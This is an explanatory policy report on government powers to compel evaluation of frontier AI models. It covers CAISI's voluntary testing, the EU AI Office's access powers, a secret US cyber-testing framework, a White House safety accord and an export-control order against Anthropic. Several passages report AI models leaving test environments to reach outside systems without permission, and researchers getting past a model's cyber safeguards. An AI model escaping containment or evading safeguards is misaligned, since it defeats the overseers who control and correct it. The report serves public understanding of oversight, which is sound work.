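# Can Governments Compel AI Evaluation and Certification? The Powers and Capacity of CAISI and the EU AI Office

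## Voluntary testing, compulsory evaluation and certification

The companies that build advanced AI models also test them, and they mostly decide what to test for and how much to publish. Since 2023, governments have set up their own offices to examine the models, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Both are responsible for evaluating the most capable models, often called frontier models. Most of these are kept on company servers, where outsiders can examine them only as far as the company allows.

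Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. The power is subject to conditions, and the EU issues no certificate for these models, so not every model must pass an evaluation before release. CAISI has no compulsory powers and tests closed models only when their developers agree, although other parts of the US government do have compulsory powers that apply to AI developers.

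### Crash tests and licences

In a crash test, a laboratory drives a car into a barrier and records what happens to the dummy inside. Licensing the car for sale is a separate decision, in which an authority compares those measurements with a written requirement and concludes that the car passes. The crash test alone does not change anyone's right to sell the car.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard for this field, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure, a definition that does not include passing or failing.

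An *audit* is an outside check of a developer's claims, processes or compliance. It may include evaluations, but it also covers how the developer works. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine how a company guards its models against theft, uses them internally and makes decisions about safety. They include these practices because a model can do harm without ever going on sale, and a test of the finished product would miss that harm.

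*Certification* is a formal statement by an independent body that a model, system or organisation meets a stated standard. If the maker issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. The issuing body repeats its checks to keep a certificate valid, and can suspend or withdraw it. Repeated checks matter more for AI than for cars because developers keep changing their models after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own, and works as a licence only where a law makes it a condition of sale.

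*Accreditation* is official recognition that a body, such as the crash laboratory, is competent to audit or certify others.

*Conformity assessment* has two meanings. ISO/IEC uses it for the whole field, including testing and certification. In the European Commission's online text of the EU's AI Act, *Article 3* limits the term to "high-risk" AI systems, which are products for listed sensitive uses, such as biometrics and recruitment, or parts of products that EU safety law already covers. A recruitment tool built on a large language model may therefore need a conformity assessment even though the model itself does not.

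Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, as worded before amendments in 2026, most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act require only "internal control", which means that the provider (the company that puts a system or model on the market) assesses itself. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, check some biometric systems and some products covered by existing safety laws. The European Commission's *Article 75* makes the AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of certain high-risk systems, including some that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Office may pass this work to notified bodies. The high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They apply to systems, and the Act does not provide for certification of the models themselves.

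### The two offices

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order of President Biden. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", an order described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the office almost the same tasks, nearly word for word,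 as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* did at the first renaming, mostly with "SI" in place of "AI". Both lists include voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards, and neither includes a power to require anything.

The European Commission created the AI Office slightly later, through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), before the AI Act had become law. The Office is part of the Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology, not an independent agency, and the directorate supplied its first officials. References to the AI Office in the Act are to be read as references to the Commission. The founding decision gave the Office two tasks that can conflict: investigating breaches of the rules on general-purpose models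 and speeding up the spread of trustworthy AI in Europe.

### Four duties that "mandatory testing" can mean

A politician who promises mandatory testing of AI could have any of these duties in mind:

1. The developer must test its own model.
2. The developer must report the results, to a regulator or to the public.
3. The developer must let a government, or experts whom the government appoints, test the model.
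4. The developer must hold a certificate before it releases the model.

A law can impose any one of these requirements without the others. A developer that must only test its own model can choose easy tests and keep the results private. A reporting duty makes the developer disclose the results, but the regulator still has to rely on the developer's account of how the tests went. Brundage and colleagues note that published information rarely shows under what conditions a company ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings. Government testing gives the government its own evidence, but does not by itself delay a model's release, and the model may have been on sale for months when testing starts.

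Under a certification duty, a developer cannot release a model until the government certifies it, so an official who is slow, short of staff or undecided holds up the release. Under the other three duties, the developer can release the model anyway. Certification is therefore by far the heaviest of the four duties for developers. It is also the most demanding for the state, which has to decide on every model in time.

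The EU has versions of the first three duties for what the Act calls models with systemic risk. These are general-purpose models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold the European Commission is reviewing. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and give documents to the authorities. Government testing is more a reserve power than a routine one. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate systemic risks.

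Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July, the European Commission can also keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if it sees a risk of serious damage and what appears at first sight to be a breach of the Act. For that company, the effect is close to certification, but the Commission has to act first and show grounds. CAISI cannot impose any of the four duties.

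### What a compulsory scheme needs

A scheme that compels evaluation has six parts: a legal duty, access to the model, a standard to test against, a body that gives a verdict, a sanction, and the capacity to use all of these.

Without a legal duty to undergo testing, a developer can decline it or stop cooperating when the findings become awkward. Brundage and colleagues found that developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of outsiders' work under contract. Careless companies also avoid the burden of scrutiny that careful ones accept, which leaves the public exposed to the weakest firms. CAISI's testing is voluntary as a matter of deliberate policy. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of a place where someone could check whether a model is safe, and added "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now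 Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

How much a test can find depends on the tester's access to the model. A tester with only an API, the channel through which customers' software sends requests to a model and receives answers, sees what a customer sees. A tester with the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can examine its internal workings. The Commission's July rules let it demand access to everything the provider's own employees can reach, and have the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation. CAISI needed no such power to assess the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, because their developers published the weights for anyone to download. Compulsion matters for closed models, which include those of the leading American companies.

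If a model completes four in ten of the hacking tasks, only a **standard** can settle whether that is too many, and for the most part nobody has written one. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft CAISI guide to measuring "uplift", roughly how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Even in final form, a measurement guide would not set a limit on acceptable uplift. Without a standard, an office with every legal power would have no firm basis for refusing a model, however many results it collected.

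A body also has to give the **verdict**, or the developer and its critics will each interpret the same report their own way. The Commission can decide that a provider has broken the Act, but that is a verdict on the provider's conduct. It has no procedure for certifying that a model is safe enough to sell.

A duty without a sanction has about the same force as a request, and the sanction has to outweigh what a company gains by refusing. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) gives the EU's maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and estimates that it would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The AI Office can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

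Capacity is easy to overlook because a law can be complete without providing it. A right to demand a model's weights is of little use to an office without engineers who can work with them and secure computers to store them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. More money would not solve the whole problem. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can give. Ruling out serious deception by the company requires one of the upper two, which they consider not yet technically feasible for anyone.

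An incomplete scheme can still be useful. Pre-release testing by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, uncovered safety problems that developers then fixed, although no law required them to take part. But such a scheme cannot get the same result from a developer that is unwilling to cooperate.

### Between consent and compulsion

A good deal of government testing falls somewhere between free choice and legal force. The company may refuse, but refusing would cost it something.

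Government contracts are the clearest example of how voluntary testing could become a practical requirement. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, and NIST says the agreement is meant to support AI evaluation. If federal buyers come to expect tested models, a developer could still legally refuse testing but would lose the government as a customer. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into government contracts, with stricter ones for uses such as health and defence.

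It is harder to judge how much companies cooperate out of goodwill. In September 2026 the heads of AI companies met at the White House and signed voluntary commitments to internal evaluations, independent outside audits and oversight by their boards. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the president then gave a new task force 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI. Because the executives signed while the government was still deciding how to treat them, their commitments were voluntary only in a limited sense. CAISI may benefit from the same pressure. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House, and companies would presumably find it harder to refuse a request backed by the White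 House than one from a standards institute.

The EU deliberately built some of this pressure into its system. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and companies that don't sign must still meet every duty in the Act. But under the Commission's guidelines, as Christoph reports, signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code and Meta did not. The Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with a company before it demands access to a model. The company doesn't have to cooperate in that dialogue, but it knows that the Office can demand access next.

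One way to place an arrangement on this scale is by what happens to a company that refuses. Under a legal duty, the statute sets a penalty with an upper limit, which the company can contest in court. In the grey zone, the consequences depend on how much the company wants the government's business and on who is in office. Such pressure needs no legislation and can start or stop within weeks, but it has little effect on a developer that sells nothing to the government and does not care about its approval.

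The EU's formal powers are similarly limited. They apply to companies that put models on the European market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development before they reach a market. A developer willing to give up European customers can avoid the AI Office's powers by keeping its model off the European market.

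## CAISI's legal authority and its voluntary testing agreements

Congress has never passed a law that creates CAISI or gives it duties. The office works under the general authority of NIST, which does not regulate companies. The Commerce Secretary sets CAISI's tasks and can change them without congressional approval. Some members of Congress have proposed bills that would establish the office by law.

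CAISI can therefore do roughly what a private laboratory could do, but with the standing of a government body. It can sign agreements with developers, test the models they hand over, download and test models whose weights are public, and publish guidance. It cannot demand access to a closed model, or delay or block a release. If its testers found that an unreleased model gave real help to someone making a chemical weapon, they could warn the developer and other agencies, but CAISI itself could not stop the developer from releasing the model.

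In its current mission statement, NIST gives CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention models that deceive their own developers. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This could make cooperation with the EU's AI Office awkward, because the Office enforces the kind of rules that CAISI may have to oppose.

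### How an agreement works

NIST signed the first two agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated both. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. That is a substantial number for a small office, but the total does not show how many different models CAISI examined, how many tests took place before release, or how often a finding changed what a company did.

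Companies mainly provide access to their models. The 2024 agreements let NIST receive major new models both before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Access before release matters most because the developer can fix a problem before customers encounter it. Access after release lets testers examine the version people use, which may differ from the one they tested earlier.

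TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that developers give CAISI some models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A finished commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it for help with a cyberattack may learn only that it refuses. Without those refusals, the tester can measure how much the model could help someone who stole it or found a way around its safeguards. Only the developer of a closed model can supply such a version. This is probably the most valuable thing CAISI gets from an agreement, and it cannot get it from a company that declines.

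Some tests also require classified information. For example, an evaluator can't judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent is correct without knowing the correct answer, which the government may have classified. The agreements therefore allow testing in classified settings. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so it has to work with others on the classified ones. NIST lists the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among CAISI's partners.

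The findings go to the developer and to officials, and the public has no right to them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Who in government sees the findings may also be changing. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former officials said that CAISI, which has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the office more prominence and money.

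A company can leave its agreement with CAISI. Neither NIST nor the Congressional Research Service describes any penalty for leaving, and no statute lets CAISI impose one. CAISI would keep what it had learned from the company's earlier models, but it wouldn't see the next closed model until paying customers did. A company could also stay in the agreement and cooperate less, by sending a model later or with its safeguards still on. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because they can't see what access CAISI gets or the results of its tests.

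### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a second voluntary arrangement, under the security agencies. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build it. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. Section 3 does not mention CAISI.

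Clause 3(a) calls for a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The agencies also had to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the agency responsible for electronic spying and code-breaking, makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. The order contains no public definition, so developers cannot tell from published information whether their models will qualify, and outside researchers cannot check whether the threshold is sensible. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

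Under clause 3(b), a developer can do three things if it wishes:

1. It can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

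The 30-day period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months ahead of the public. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms of the order. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review might be too short to find the risks, that major developers might decline to take part, and that the agencies might define covered models too narrowly.

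Trump added in clause 3(c) that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. An official therefore could not use section 3 to require a company to get permission before launching a model.

Clause 3(c) applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers other laws already give federal agencies, so the order does not rule out the government blocking a model under those laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that felt pressed into "voluntary" review would need some other legal ground to sue. A president can also rescind an executive order by issuing another, as Trump did with President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office.

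Trump had called off the signing of a stricter order in May. He said he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order he signed in June addresses that concern through the 30-day limit and clause 3(c). It also leaves developers free to release a model while the government still has doubts about it.

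### The framework that remains secret

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time, at the start of August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests measure whether a model can be used for hacking and that the government invites developers to take part. Officials then briefed a few companies and told them the document would stay private.

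That decision made it harder for other companies to volunteer. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not opt in because they would not know what they were agreeing to. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

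On 10 September the framework was still confidential. CBS News found that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. The public learned about participation mostly from the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the document in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on 1 September. The first batch of 132 pages was almost entirely blacked out, as pictures of the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show. The group then narrowed its request to the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms of a related clearinghouse for software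 vulnerabilities.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report by a small news site, describes the index of withheld records that came with the refusal. Officials withheld all seven pages of the framework, which is dated 31 July, partly under a national security exemption, and said they could not separate out any part for release. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's earlier defence of the secrecy. In September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a spokesperson argued that the government did not have to share material widely merely because it was unclassified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons, and the framework was still secret in early November.

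Twenty-eight of the index's 30 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first dates from 25 June, about five weeks before the framework was finished, and the last from 17 September. The government says the partners come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. So the government regularly had a say in which customers got a model first.

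In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes for Protect Democracy that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The public evidence does not establish that kind of licensing. It shows officials clearing early customers, which the order allows if the developer agrees, but not forbidding a release. Outsiders cannot check, however, whether a developer would face consequences for ignoring the government's choice of partners. After the framework, the most helpful document might be a draft executive order from 24 May, which the government cites on its legal authority. The government withheld both.

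### The White House accord

The framework deals with hacking, but over the summer the companies disclosed a different problem, which was that their own models had entered outside systems without permission. Anthropic reported four such cases, in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 29 September, Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

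The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
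2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord goes further than Executive Order 14409 in having controls that run throughout training, which could catch accidents that happen before release. A government tester who sees a model 30 days before its first release can do nothing about an accident that happened during training, and several of the summer's incidents happened during testing inside the companies. But the government has no role in any of the accord's four layers. The company picks the auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The text quoted by The Western Journal does not require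 anyone to publish the findings or send them to CAISI.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators. The accord was a bigger change for the administration, whose officials had distrusted many of the groups best placed to do such evaluations because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development.

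Plans for monitoring the accord have been vague from the start. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump linked the Force to the accord, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the first announcements that gave the Force a role in enforcing the companies' promises.

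The Force's 120-day report to the president is to cover AI risks and standards for advanced models. The Force's reported charter also includes the question of whether AI companies should have to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards, which could lead to a legal duty to do so. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* relays this part of the charter from other media. It adds that Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue with the industry, much as banks and their regulators worked out models of financial risk. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

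Members of the Force met the six companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the results, which the White House announced after the meeting. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will implement its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

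The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, which is a little odd. Until the end of January, an auditor would have to judge each company's controls against that company's promises or the auditor's own idea of good practice. The companies will also have a large part in writing the standards. According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a report from Brazil, they agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

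OpenAI has given the clearest account so far of what the outside checks could look like. In November it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that will examine its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they can access source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and will test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards.

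This access is substantial, and OpenAI said that the work supports its commitments under the accord. OpenAI also chose the four organisations and agreed with each on what to study. Goodfire will publish what it discovers, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Outside organisations can discover a lot under such an arrangement, as long as the company wants them to.

### Whether voluntary testing is enough

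Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to results. Five leading American developers agreed to let CAISI test their models although no law required it, and some handed over unreleased models with the safeguards removed. Engineers who want a government laboratory to find their mistakes will probably explain how a model works and help when a test breaks, whereas a company that cooperates only to avoid a fine could hand over the minimum and have its lawyers answer the questions. The voluntary approach is also quick. The agencies finished the August framework within the 60 days set by the order, which few legislatures could match.

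The major American developers have not all joined the same arrangement, which weakens the claim that every one of them has joined. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five companies in the 2024 and May 2026 agreements with CAISI. Microsoft is one of those five but did not sign the accord. The government has not disclosed who takes part in the secret framework. Even a complete list of companies would not show whether each of them submits every important model, or how early.

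The present arrangement also leaves a gap in coverage of smaller and newer developers. A company can hardly volunteer for a framework that nobody has briefed it on, and a new company could reach the frontier without signing an agreement. The arrangement covers most of the leading developers of 2026 largely because there are so few of them.

The objection that companies control access is harder to answer, because it applies even to the companies that cooperate. They decide when CAISI gets a model and in what form, and they can stop providing access. If CAISI found a serious flaw a week before a launch, and a rival was about to release a similar model, the developer might well delay and fix the flaw, as developers have done with other problems. But if it decided to launch anyway, CAISI could not prevent it, and the public might never learn about the warning.

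Secrecy also makes the voluntary system's record hard to judge. More than 40 completed evaluations are good evidence that companies will take part, but much weaker evidence of whether they will act on a finding that costs them money, because the public cannot see what the testers found or what the companies did next. When a model causes harm after release, outsiders cannot tell whether the government missed the danger, warned about it, or never tested the model.

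This evidence suggests that voluntary testing lets the government learn a good deal about the models of companies willing to cooperate. But it doesn't guarantee that any particular model will be tested, and it gives CAISI no power to act on a bad result. Publishing the framework and the names of participants would make the system easier to trust, but a developer could still refuse testing.

Developers may also cooperate partly because other parts of the government have powers that CAISI lacks. In June 2026, the month of the executive order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect the industry's willingness to comply. A developer deciding whether to let CAISI test its next model has good reason to consider what the rest of the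 government could do if it refused.

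## Other US legal powers that can compel AI developers

CAISI cannot keep a model off the market, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models within hours. The department used export controls, which restrict what Americans may send abroad or disclose to foreigners. Other agencies can demand documents from an AI developer, refuse to buy from it or take it to court. Congress wrote the laws behind these powers for other purposes, so most of them apply only in specific circumstances, such as when there is a risk of espionage or a developer makes a misleading claim to customers.

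### The export-control order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that do defensive security work. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

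Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, for the government's side. He called the weakness grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do.

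On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The company needed an individual licence before it could provide either model to any foreign country or "foreign person", and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers as well as customers abroad.

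Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. It complied under protest and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that the exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter did not mention Fable, so the version built for the public stayed off even though it had more safeguards than Mythos. That makes sense if the worry was who gets the model, because officials could check a list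 of 100 institutions far more easily than they could check the general public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed "diversion risks", meaning the chance that a model ends up with the wrong users.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, list what Anthropic had agreed to do:

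- look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic trained a new filter to block the method that Amazon had found, and says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for the tests. CAISI has no power to demand anything, but it tested Fable while its parent department was keeping the model off the market. This is the closest the US has come to compulsory evaluation, although no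 rule required the test and nobody published a standard that Fable had to meet.

### The two legal grounds

Commerce usually controls exports by publishing a list of items that need a licence. It can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction needs one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter and cited two provisions.

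One was the section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 numbered 4817 in the US Code. The official text on govinfo requires federal agencies to first identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, through a process that includes a public comment period. The Commerce Secretary then controls the export of those technologies, and may begin by informing a person that they need a licence. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It is therefore unclear whether the agencies had put models like Fable through that process before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

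The other provision was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes as *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The bureau may require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave this risk as the reason for the order. Under the same section, officials must review applications "with a presumption of denial". The default is therefore refusal, whereas a company seeking a certificate can normally expect to receive it if it meets the standard.

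Lawyers raised two main objections. The more basic one is that using a model over the internet may not be an export, because a customer abroad only sends prompts and receives answers while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. An analysis on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Companies had relied on those opinions for years. Many in Congress seem to have read the law the same way. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January to give the bureau power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had it.

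The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, under a rule that treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that chatting with a model releases the technology behind it. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Commerce could reply that access does give away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay considers the exclusion of object code a problem for that argument.

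Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain other items, and some of a model's answers could fit that definition, such as answers that help someone build a controlled hacking tool. On this theory, a ban on all foreign access is a precaution that makes sense only if the model's safeguards cannot stop such answers, so the legal case would depend on a fact that Anthropic and the government disputed.

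The other objection is that the order reaches too far. Section 744.22 covers the military intelligence services of a few countries, yet the order shut out a bank in Tokyo and a hospital in Oslo. The Mondaq analysis accepts that the public record gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export law. It dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court never ruled on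 whether remote use of a model is an export, so Commerce can argue again that it is.

Export controls could force a company to test its models, because the government can make testing a condition of granting a licence or lifting the licence requirement. They would be a poor basis for testing every model, because they address the danger that a foreign adversary will use the technology. They are harder to apply to a model that might deceive its American users or help an American make a pathogen. A developer that learned to verify nationality could sell a model to US citizens and permanent residents without a licence. Export controls also do little about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

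### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it initially gave only about 20 government-approved companies access to the model. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected to need government approval for each customer.

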